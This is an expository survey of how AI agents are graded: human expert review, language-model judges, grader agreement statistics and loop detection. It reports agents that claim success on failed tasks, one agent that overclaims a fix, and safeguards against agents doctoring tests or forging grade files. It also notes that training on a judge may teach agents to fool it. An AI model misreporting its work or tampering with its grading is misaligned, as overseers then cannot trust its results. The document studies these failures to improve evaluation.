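Automated tests can't measure whether a sales presentation or an architect's drawing is good enough, so some benchmarks use people as the main graders. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on work that a professional had done. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has released, experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked the model's work against the professional's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best among the first models tested, and the experts rated 47.6% of its work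 as good as the professional's or better. In later results, the top model reached roughly 74%.

Two experts often disagreed about the same piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues give each verdict a value *H* of 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, then measure agreement as

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

averaged over pairs of experts. A win and a tie therefore count as half an agreement. The average was 71%, while two people choosing a winner by tossing coins would reach 50%.

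GDPval also had new experts review cases where GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better. The experts rated the work bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". A model that loses in GDPval has therefore often still produced work that a customer could use.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's output as the commissioned work. They bought 240 past projects from freelancers in fields such as animation, product design and architecture, each with the client's brief and the work the freelancer delivered. Three evaluators compared each agent's version with the freelancer's, and the majority decided. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy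 every item and still look unprofessional.

They report that evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This sounds far better than GDPval's 71%, but nearly all the agents' work was unacceptable, and the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. If two evaluators each accepted 2.5% of the work at random, they would agree on

0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95.1%

of cases. The 94.4% is therefore almost no evidence that the evaluators could pick out the few good pieces. Better evidence comes from audits. The researchers rechecked every piece that the evaluators had accepted, and two of them examined 50 random projects without finding any good work that the evaluators had turned down. When evaluators compared two agents with each other, a harder judgement, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance.

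Scores have risen since. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5 when the results came out in July 2026. Some of the rise probably comes from the harness. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours and a second agent to criticise its drafts. Mazeika and colleagues expected their evaluators to agree less often once agents' mistakes became harder to spot, so the 94.4% agreement rate may not apply to these newer results.

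One of the newer projects shows how much skill a reviewer needs. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a crude, misshapen 3D model and a convincing picture that it had made with an image generator. A reviewer had to open the model in the right software to discover that the picture wasn't rendered from it.

Both benchmarks use human graders, but their scores aren't comparable. GPT-5 beat the professional in 39% of GDPval's comparisons but succeeded on only 1.7% of the freelance projects. The choice of tasks probably explains most of this gap. The median freelance project took a person 11.5 hours, compared with 5 hours for the median task in GDPval's released set, and Mazeika and colleagues left most writing work out of the freelance benchmark because AI could already do much of it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value”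 benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that an agent could take over a whole job.

### Research judged by the people who did it

Research questions are even more open-ended, because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got each paper's research question, $3,000 to spend on model calls, access to graphics chips and, after an extension, six days. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference submission.

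The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had supplied code to reproduce their results. Both papers might well have passed an automatic check that the code ran and produced the stated numbers. The reviewers objected to the reasoning. In one paper, the agent had tried a handful of ways to detect from a model's inner workings that its input data had changed. None worked, and the agent concluded that no such method would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

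The reviewers weren't neutral. They knew an agent had written the papers, had spent months on their own approach to the same question, and were co-authors of the study. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. But some of the faults weren't a matter of taste. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness led to similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues have published the agent's paper and records for the one project that is now public, so other experts can check the reviewers' verdict.

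Blind review by strangers would remove the reviewers' stake in the answer, but its decisions are partly random. Kirgis and colleagues point to two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Both figures hold if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and only half of its choices match the other's, so committees can agree on 75% of all papers and still disagree about half of those each accepts. A developer can exploit this randomness by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the accepted ones.

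### Where expert verdicts come apart

Some disagreement comes from unclear task instructions. In METR's first study, one task asked for a function that performs an operation on every item in a list. The human version returned nothing, while the agent's version returned the list. The instructions didn't specify what the function should return, and the tests didn't check it. A reviewer comparing the two versions could easily mistake this difference for an error.

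Customers also leave out things they consider obvious. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5's work got worse, partly because the model had trouble working out what the customer needed. Fuller instructions make grading fairer, but they remove the task of working out what the customer wants, which is a large part of many professions.

Other disagreement is plain error, and more reviewers can reduce it. If every comparison in GDPval had a right answer and experts erred independently, each would have to be right with a probability *a* such that

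*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.71, which gives *a* ≈ 0.82

A majority of three such experts would be right about 91% of the time. But adding reviewers doesn't correct a bias they share. GDPval's experts could sometimes recognise a model by its style, and Grok's output occasionally included its own name. If most experts distrust work they believe a machine produced, their majority vote will reflect that distrust. And where experts disagree because their tastes differ, there is no right answer.

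Human review is better at finding requirements that automatic tests miss than at measuring an exact success rate. One clear case of working code without documentation is enough to show that a test suite doesn't check for documentation. An acceptance rate is much less certain, because it depends on who the reviewers are, how strict they are and how long they spend on each review.

Human review is also expensive. An expert's first review of a GDPval task took 109 minutes on average, over a quarter of the time needed to do the task. Grading one model on 220 tasks, with nine comparisons per task at over an hour each, takes about 2,000 hours or more. Reviews in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* took only 11 minutes each because most of the work had obvious faults, but the paper still lists the cost of review as an obstacle to testing new agents often.

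Checking an agent's work also takes customers time. GPT-5 finished GDPval's tasks about 90 times faster than the experts. But if an expert reviews each result and redoes the task whenever the model's version is worse, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that using the model makes the work only 1.12 times faster.

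## Tests of language models as graders

Expert review is too slow for most runs, and automatic checks require a new program for every task, so many developers use language models as judges. In tests, the judges' accuracy ranges from about 90% to little better than guessing, depending largely on what information the judge is given and which runs it has to tell apart.

### How a model judge works

The simplest model judges read the trajectory and answer one question. One of the judges that Advani tested on customer-service runs answered true or false to whether the agent had completed the user's task, and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. To calculate an AUC, Advani converted each answer into a risk of failure. An answer of "true" with a confidence of 0.9 gives a risk of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and an answer of "false" with a confidence of 0.6 gives a risk of 0.6. Other judges give a separate verdict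 on each item of a rubric, or compare the agent's work with a reference solution.

Deciding what to show the judge is harder. A web run can produce more screenshots than fit in a model's context window, but the last one alone may not show what happened earlier. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a judge called WebJudge that works in three steps. First, it lists the key requirements in the instruction. Then it describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and discards those below a threshold. Finally, it uses the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent completed the task. WebJudge ignores the agent's closing message, partly because some agents don't write one and because these messages often contain false statements.

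Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, found that a plain judge, shown screenshots taken at regular intervals, did as well as or better than most purpose-built judges on phone tasks. The sharpness of the screenshots mattered more than their number. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, accuracy was 91.2% with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% with 192 heavily shrunken ones, at about the same cost.

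Evaluators then have to check the judge. *Skill Coverage* (2026) first tests whether people agree with one another on a sample of runs, then whether the judge agrees with them on the same sample. It then freezes the judge's prompt, the evidence format and the labels before grading the remaining runs. If the evaluator changed the prompt later, the measured agreement would no longer apply.

In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 runs using the same instructions and records as the judge. This tests whether the judge interprets the records as people do, but not whether the records contain enough information to grade the runs correctly. For example, if the records don't show that a refund went to the wrong account, the annotators and the judge could both pass the run. Only a comparison with the true end state would reveal the error.

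### Judges on web, desktop and phone tasks

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, tested 12 judges on 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks, which experts had labelled as successes or failures. They measured *precision*, the share of a grader's passes that the experts also passed, and *recall*, the share of the experts' passes that the grader found. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of successes a grader reports relative to the true number:

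| Grader | Precision | Recall | Reported successes / true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 1.19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 1.40 |
| The judge from *NNetNav* | 52.5% | 82.4% | 1.57 |

The rules report a third too few successes because they miss many valid solutions, such as a suitable second-hand phone that isn't the one in the answer key. The judges report too many successes. GPT-4o had the highest precision of the judges, yet 30% of the runs it passed had failed. The experts also made mistakes, since a second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of the runs that Lù and colleagues double-checked.

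The judges were much worse at detecting side effects, such as buying things the user hadn't asked for. When GPT-4o mini flagged a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time. It was more reliable when it flagged repetition, but more information can make a judge worse at detecting loops. When GPT-4o mini was given both a screenshot and a text outline of the final page, it found only 16.8% of the repetitive runs, with a precision of 92.5%. With neither, it found 59.1% of them, with a precision of 78.1%.

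*OpenComputer* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that fixed rules miss many successes. On 120 computer tasks, its hard-coded checks matched the human verdict 113 times, while a model judge matched it 95 times. The checks read the exact state of the application, but the judge had to infer it from partial evidence, such as a small visible part of a terminal. The checks tested were the benchmark's final version, so other benchmarks' rules may not do as well. The judge agreed with people on 92.2% of individual requirements but only 79% of whole tasks, because one misjudged requirement can change the verdict on a task.

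WebJudge agreed with people on about 85% of web runs, and the success rates it reported differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 points. The difference in success rates is smaller than the 15% disagreement on individual runs because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel. For example, a judge that misgrades 15% of an agent's runs and overstates the agent's success rate by 3.8 points wrongly passes 9.4% of the runs and wrongly fails 5.6%. WebJudge is accurate enough for a rough comparison of agents, but not for deciding which particular runs to trust.

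Xue and colleagues built WebJudge to grade agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Developers had reported success rates close to 90% on an older benchmark, WebVoyager. Human reviewers found that the best agent, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. Xue and colleagues attribute part of this gap to WebVoyager's judge, but WebVoyager's tasks were also easier. A simple agent that searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a WebVoyager sample and 22% of an Online-Mind2Web sample.

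Later judges have graded phone runs more accurately. Wang and colleagues collected 931 runs in 68 apps and tested six judge designs with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The judge design from AgentRewardBench, adapted for phones, scored 83% to 89%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the design, but this holds only when they leave out the two weakest designs. Across all six, the design explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the model explained 21%.

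They then examined the runs that at least four of the five purpose-built designs got wrong. There were 48 of these with GPT-5-mini and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and the most common causes were quite different:

| Judge model | Error | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Relied on the last screenshot and missed earlier evidence of success | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | Didn't recognise an unfamiliar sign of success | 9 |
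| GPT-5-mini | Passed a screen that looked right without checking the answer | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | Missed a change that left no trace on the screen | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Overlooked a condition, such as finding the nearest car park | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Accepted partly finished work | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Passed a screen that looked right without checking the answer | 17 |

GPT-5-mini was too strict in 30 of its 48 cases, and Qwen was too lenient in 71 of its 78. A developer who switches judges may therefore see success rates jump even though the agents haven't changed. According to Wang and colleagues, the choice of judge could move an agent up to 13 places in the rankings. Giving judges more screenshots might fix their reliance on the last one, but it won't show them changes that never appear on screen.

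### Telling false success from real success

Overall accuracy doesn't show how well judges do on the hardest cases. Many agents that fail say so or transfer the customer to a colleague, which makes the failure easy to spot. Advani examined harder cases called false successes, where the agent claims to have finished a task that it failed.

The first set of runs was 9,876 customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench's public leaderboard. Of these, 1,730 had failed the database check. Advani searched the closing messages of the failed runs for claims of success, such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and for admissions of failure, such as "I cannot". A failed run with a claim and no admission counted as a false success. There were 616 false successes (36% of the failures), 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A human check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

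False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. They made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail sections but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check and change the state of the system. The customer's access may discourage false claims, but only telecom has this feature, so other explanations can't be ruled out.

The second set came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for things like payments and music. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani could label their claims without interpreting any text. Two of the four agent designs always recorded success when they finished, so Advani excluded them. Of the remaining 1,879 failed runs with an explicit claim, the agent had claimed success in 1,425 (76%).

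| | τ²-Bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the graders had to tell apart | False and real successes | False successes and honest failures |
| Best AUC of a model judge | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| AUC of a text classifier | 0.83 | 0.95 |

On τ²-Bench, Advani tried five judge models with five prompts, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 0.64. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the list of expected actions, even though the specification contained the information it needed to do much better, at least where the specification was right.

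The AppWorld result is much weaker evidence against judges. Every run in that test had failed, so the correct answer to "Did the agent successfully complete its task?" was always no. A perfect judge that gave this answer with the same confidence every time would have an AUC of 0.5, so the score of 0.54 doesn't show whether judges can recognise an unfinished task. Advani trained the classifier for a different task, separating false claims from honest ones.

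Advani attributes the τ²-Bench result to judges trusting confident closing language. The best evidence comes from comparing false successes with honest failures on that benchmark. All of these runs had failed, so a judge that ignored tone should again have an AUC of about 0.5. The AUCs were between 0.18 and 0.30, so judges usually rated the honest failures as more likely to have failed. Some difference is reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. But removing the closing message also improved the results of four of the five judges, which supports Advani's explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.58 to 0.64, which is still poor, so confident language can't be the only problem.

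Advani also suggests that judges on AppWorld mistake long sequences of actions for completed work. The support for this is weak, since Advani doesn't report how judges' verdicts changed with length. False successes averaged fewer calls than honest failures on easy tasks (23 against 37) but more on hard tasks (51 against 34).

The τ²-Bench labels also have weaknesses. A run is labeled a false success if it fails the database check and the agent's message is confident, even if the message accurately describes what the agent did. An agent that invents a refund therefore gets the same label as one that truthfully reports a refund but pays it to the wrong card. The answer key can also be wrong. If the leaderboard used the airline tasks that Anthropic later corrected, some of the runs labeled false successes had actually succeeded. Errors in those tasks can't explain the whole result, because less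 than a third of the false successes came from the airline section.

The classifiers had an advantage over the judges because they learned from labelled runs. They counted words and short phrases, or types of call on AppWorld, and learned which ones went with false success. Advani kept the training and test tasks separate, but both came from the same benchmark. When a classifier learned from airline runs and had to grade retail ones, or the reverse, its AUC fell to 0.69 or less. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new section raised the simplest version's AUC back to 0.83. None of the judges' prompts included labelled examples, so it is unclear how much such examples would narrow the gap between the judges and the classifiers.

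Advani also claims that classifiers find four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. If reviewers check the riskiest 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the judge 13%. But these figures come from different mixes of runs. The share of false successes in each test set follows from the share flagged, the precision and the recall:

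classifier: 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 ≈ 7%, and judge: 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13 ≈ 45%

When 45% of the runs are false successes, reviewing 10% of the runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. The judge found 13%, which is still poor even against that limit. AUC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the share of false successes, and the classifier still does clearly better on it.

All five judge models came out before 2026. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, performed best, so current models may well do better, but nobody has repeated the test with them.

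### What judges and people disagree about

A judge may also have to decide whether an agent behaved safely. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), two agents attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. Two model judges and human annotators decided whether the agent had acted safely in each run. One judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of runs, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

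The annotators passed only about 35% of the runs, so a judge that failed every run would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time. In some languages, the judges tested agreed with the annotators no more often than such a judge would have.

The annotators and judges sometimes disagreed about whether a task was malicious. The annotators considered a request to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one malicious, but the judges classified it as harmless. They also disagreed about partial compliance. If an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, the annotators failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because no harm had resulted. A judge could also contradict itself. One noted that the agent had begun the task and then recorded an "outright refusal".

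The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both judges were stricter than people in Mandarin Chinese. Different people annotated different languages, so this could reflect the annotators as much as the judges. The judges' first prompt had caused errors because it described only ways to fail, so the organisers rewrote it to define passes as well.

Judges agree with people more often when the question is narrow. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a test of agents that analyse data over time, a judge and a human annotator agreed on 94.5% of decisions about whether an answer covered a required point and 98.4% of decisions about whether a claim was accurate. They agreed only 76% of the time on the quality of the analysis.

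Even high agreement between two graders may be mostly due to chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a model judge with a rule-based measure of whether an agent's answer is supported by what its tools returned. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, but the judge approved 6.4% of the answers and the rule 20.9%, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09. Evaluators who report raw agreement should also report how often each grader approves an answer.

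### Grading the same work twice

A judge can give different verdicts on the same work because language models usually generate text partly at random. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) measured this at Meta, where they had an agent build coding benchmarks from the company's software. They ran every agent setting three times on two of these benchmarks, then graded the results twice with GPT-5.5 and once with Claude Opus 4.8.

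Up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs, probably because both the agents' patches and the judge's readings of them varied. The agreement between GPT-5.5's two gradings is a better measure of the judge's own consistency. It was 0.81 on Scott's π, a statistic closely related to kappa. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this means the two gradings differed on at most (1 − 0.81) × 0.5 = 9.5% of patches.

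Such flips make a single verdict unreliable but largely cancel out over many tasks. Differences between repeats explained almost none of the variation in scores, while the choice of grader explained 11% to 24%. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the agents in the same order as GPT-5.5 but gave scores about 11.5 points higher. With a pass mark of 75 out of 100, a patch that GPT-5.5 scored at 70 would typically get about 81 from Opus and pass. Repeated grading wouldn't remove this difference, so Shahidi and colleagues freeze the grader along with the benchmark and advise resetting the pass mark whenever the grader changes.

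*SkillForgeBench* (2026) breaks each task into many small decisions, and its judge was more consistent. Two gradings of the same work differed on 3.3% of 941 decisions, about as often as each differed from a human reviewer (about 3.5%). The narrow questions probably account for some of this consistency, but the tasks also differed from Meta's.

### Judges that inspect and run the work

A judge with tools can open the files, run the program and compare the result with the agent's claims, some of which it could not check by reading the trajectory alone. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge for 60 software tasks written by senior engineers. The requests are deliberately vague, such as "Make this faster", and a good response may be a warning or a question instead of code.

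Each task has a hidden rubric, with 1,287 items across all tasks. When the agent finishes, a judge running on GPT-6 Sol reads the transcript, inspects the changes and runs the code. For some tasks it can also open the application in a browser. It marks each item as pass, partial or fail and cites its evidence. In 44 tasks, it also gets automatic test results, which count only as evidence. An attempt passes if it meets every item in the two most serious categories. The judge isn't told which items these are, so it can't adjust its verdicts to make an attempt pass or fail.

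More than half of these decisive items test something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent's report is true. One task asked agents to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 but opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained, and failed. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed and what it couldn't fix without the actual data. Opus's overclaim is similar to those that Advani's judges missed, although here the judge had a rubric that specified what to look for.

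Running the agent's work also gives the agent a chance to interfere with its own grading. Heiner and colleagues copy the rubric into the test environment only after the agent has finished, and stop any programs it left running. The judge ignores instructions left in the files and sees the agent's changes next to the test results, so it can see if a test was doctored. They take the final grade directly from the judge's output rather than from a file, which the agent could have forged.

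Heiner and colleagues tested three language models as judges by comparing them with a software engineer on 293 verdicts from five tasks. Gemini 4 Argon agreed with the engineer 85% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each agreed 86% of the time. A second engineer agreed with the first 85% of the time, so by this measure the models did as well as another engineer.

GPT-6 Sol, the judge that produces the published scores, isn't one of the three models tested, and Heiner and colleagues don't publish its agreement rate. They chose it after an internal comparison in which it performed on par with frontier models at a much lower price. The engineers' decisions also weren't fully independent of the models' verdicts. When all three models agreed, both engineers saw the verdict before making their own decision, which may have raised every agreement rate.

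Agreement on single items also doesn't guarantee agreement on whole attempts. A task has about six decisive items on average. If a judge got each one right 86% of the time, independently, it would pass a perfect attempt only 0.86⁶ ≈ 40% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and two engineers would face the same problem, but *sudo L7* doesn't report how often judges and engineers agree on whether an attempt passes. When asked which of two attempts was better, Gemini agreed with the engineer on 14 of 15 pairs and GPT-6 Astra on only 9, even though their agreement on single items was almost the same. (With so few pairs, Astra's true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 84%.)

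In the published results, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first, passing 52.2% of attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol ranks fourth, passing 33.9%. The judge is an OpenAI model, so a bias toward its developer's models can't explain why Claude models lead. Whether such a bias affects the size of the gap is unknown.

### When a judge is good enough to use

Evaluators can test a grader on work with an obvious verdict before relying on it. Shahidi and colleagues' grader compares each patch with the one that programmers merged. It passed the merged patch on all 142 tasks they tried, and it never passed a patch that only added a comment or a patch written for a different task. Patches containing only the first half of the changed files passed 8% to 28% of the time, although half the files might be enough for some tasks.

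A grader can rank models correctly and still pass too many of their attempts. In one test of deliberately bad graders, a grader was given only the agent's account of its work, without the code. It ranked the models in the expected order but passed 90% to 96% of their attempts, while the real grader passed 64% to 73%. A developer who checked only whether better models scored higher would have accepted the bad grader.

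The real grader also makes mistakes. Three engineers reviewed 58 of its verdicts and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed an agent for omitting details that were in the merged patch but not in the instructions. A reference solution helps the grader recognise good work, but it can also lead the grader to treat one programmer's choices as requirements.

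The evidence supports using a model to judge specific, written requirements when it can see the end state or run the work, and when people have checked its grades on the same kind of task. Such a judge can rank agents and pick out runs for review. The success rates it reports should be interpreted more cautiously, because they can shift by many percentage points depending on which model is the judge. An automatic check is usually a better grader if it can read the end state directly and its designers have allowed for all valid solutions.

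It is less clear whether tools solve the problem of false success. Shahidi and colleagues instructed an agent to make no changes and then claim that it had finished. Their judge, which could see both the patch and the trajectory, marked every run as failed and identified the false claim each time. But an empty patch is easy to spot. No one has yet tested whether a judge that can query the database would catch the subtler cases on τ²-Bench, where the agent did most of the work and got one detail wrong. Training an agent on a judge's verdicts could also teach it to produce whatever the judge mistakes for success, so a judge that was accurate on older agents might miss more of the new agent's failures.

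## Loops and stalls in recorded runs

A grader judges what a run achieved. To find out whether a run was still making progress, researchers mostly search its trajectory for repetition. They define repetition differently, so a step that one study counts as a loop may be normal work in another. (The endless loops that IAL-Scan looks for in source code are something else.)

### What counts as a loop

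*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows part of a run in which an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent can search for a server it hasn't visited yet and mark a server as visited. It made the same search three times and got the coordinates (3, 0) each time, because it hadn't marked the server there as visited.

Chen and colleagues call these two searches looping actions. They describe each step *t* of a run by a pair

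*x*ₜ = (κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ)

where *a*ₜ is the tool call, *o*ₜ is the observation, and κ removes differences in spacing and in the order of arguments. A step is a looping action if its pair equals that of any earlier step, however long ago. The observations must match to the last byte. The *loop rate* is the share of runs with at least one looping action.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science used two other rules when it tested agents on hacking exercises. An agent's actions count as repetitive if it calls the same tool with the same arguments in at least three consecutive turns, whatever the tool returns. Its reasoning counts as stagnant if two consecutive passages have a Jaccard similarity above 75%. Jaccard similarity is usually the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number of different words in the two texts combined. If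 two passages share 40 words and another 10 appear in only one of them, their similarity is 40/50 = 80%.

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, looks for repetition while the run is still going. Its documentation lists five patterns:

| Pattern since the last user message | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action gives the same observation | 4 times |
| The same action gives an error | 3 times |
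| The agent sends messages without user input or progress | 3 in a row |
| Two pairs of action and observation alternate | 6 cycles |
| The context window overflows repeatedly | no number given |

The detector is on by default and can halt the run. If Rossi's agent had kept resending the refused exchange, the second pattern would have caught it on the third error. The detector ignores timestamps and message numbers but compares both the agent's stated thought and its action. Read literally, that rule would let an agent repeat a command indefinitely without matching the first pattern, as long as it reworded its reasoning each time.

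*TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents from their trajectories, compares states of the environment. A *cycle* is a stretch of a run that leaves a state and comes back to it, with no smaller cycle inside. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of one step. A *loop* is a cycle that repeats the cycle immediately before it. The *loop ratio* is the share of all actions that belong to loops:

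LR = Σ (*j* − *i*) / total actions

The sum covers every loop, each running from state *i* to state *j*. Suppose an agent on a grid moves right, left, right, left and down. The first two moves bring it back to the start, which is a cycle but not yet a loop. The next two repeat that cycle, so the loop ratio is 2/5 = 40%. If the third and fourth moves had been up and down instead, the ratio would be 0. The ratio does not count the first trip into a dead end, which an agent often has to enter before it can rule it out.

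Zenkri and Brock (2026) use a looser definition in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, where they gave language models a mechanical puzzle with four interlocking joints. They count any sequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in the same attempt, even if the appearances are far apart and the actions have different results each time.

### Where the rules disagree

One example run has eight steps, A A B A B A B C, where each letter stands for a call together with its observation. In another, an agent checks on a long-running job five times and sees a new status each time.

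| Rule | A A B A B A B C | Five checks on a job |
|---|---|---|
| Same call and observation as any earlier step | flags steps 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7 | flags nothing |
| Same call in three consecutive turns | flags nothing | flags the run |
| Same call and observation four times in a row | flags nothing | flags nothing |
| Cycle that repeats the one before it | flags step 2, if the calls only read data | flags nothing, if the status is part of the state |

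Chen and colleagues would count five of the eight steps as loops. The loop ratio is only 1/8, because each call that changes nothing is its own cycle and only the second A repeats the cycle just before it.

OpenHands' rule for alternation is harder to apply because its documentation leaves the meaning of "cycle" unclear. Steps 2 to 7 alternate between A and B. These six steps reach the threshold if a cycle is one action with its observation, but the run contains only three cycles if each is a full round of A and B.

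The three-in-a-row rule fails when an agent is checking a job's status, and WebArena's harness fails on scrolling, because both ignore the observations. The agent repeats the check because it is waiting for the status to change. The joint testing exercise illustrates its rule with an agent that sent the command "HEAD NORTH" three times in a row. If the program receiving the commands was a maze, each one could have moved the agent.

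Comparing observations doesn't fully solve this problem. If the job reports "running" five times, the first rule in the table flags four of the checks and the third rule flags the run, although waiting may still be right. Neither rule takes elapsed time into account. This matters a great deal for an agent that starts software builds or waits for emails, but little in the tasks Chen and colleagues used. Those tasks come from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns static coding problems into exercises with tools.

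### What exact matching misses

An agent that searches for "trains to Berlin" and then for "Berlin trains" may get the same page twice, but the two calls don't match. A clock or a request number in the output can likewise make an old result look new.

Requiring observations to match exactly excluded few loops on CodeGym. Chen and colleagues collected examples of loops that the agent later escaped. When they accepted observations that were at least 90% similar instead of requiring identical ones, the number of usable examples rose 9%, from 9,403 to 10,265. The increase would probably be larger for logs full of timestamps.

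Loosening the match on calls has much more effect. With its full history available, an agent running on the small open model Qwen3-8B made at least one exact loop in 28.6% of tasks and at least one near-duplicate call in 75.7%. A near-duplicate call uses the same tool with slightly different arguments, or with different arguments that return the same observation. Near-duplicates were more common in the tasks that the agent solved. An agent that searches a grid row by row has to make many calls that differ by one number, so a detector that flagged near-duplicates would mostly interrupt useful work.

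Using a language model to look for repeated ideas instead of repeated text isn't reliable either, at least with older models such as the GPT-4o mini judge that Lù and colleagues tested.

Some stalls involve no repetition. In the joint testing exercise, the evaluators raised one model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15. The number of distinct tool calls rose by about 142%, while the average score fell by about 39%. None of the rules would detect an agent that makes 50 different wrong guesses, or one like Rossi's that continues after the run can no longer succeed.

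### How often agents repeat themselves

Researchers have long reported that agents repeat themselves. According to Chen and colleagues, AgentBench reported that repeating earlier content was the main reason agents ran out of turns, and MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, includes step repetition as a category.

The joint testing exercise counted it in two open models that it calls E and F. They attempted 119 hacking tasks ten times each.

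| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the same call three turns running | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Runs with stagnant reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |

The difference in reasoning is large, but part of it may be style. A model that starts every turn by restating its plan in the same words would score high on Jaccard similarity even if its actions were making progress. The printed example is a real stall. At turns 71 and 72, the agent wrote that it was giving up because the system wasn't responding to its tool calls, then called the tool for giving up. That call seems to have had no effect either, so the agent remained stuck even though it had correctly identified the problem.

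The two models also failed in different ways. On the harder benchmark, Model E reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs, compared with 19% for Model F, which often quit instead. Doubling Model E's limit barely raised its success rate. Most of Model E's runs that reached the limit had stalled well before then, whether or not they repeated a call.

*TIDE* covers more models, reporting loop ratios for 17 in five environments, from stacking blocks to online shopping. The highest is 63.3%, for Mistral-7B on FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing a grid without falling into a hole. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never exceed 0.2%. The ratio is below 5% in 53 of the 85 combinations of model and environment, although *TIDE* concludes that most of the agents have remarkably high loop ratios.

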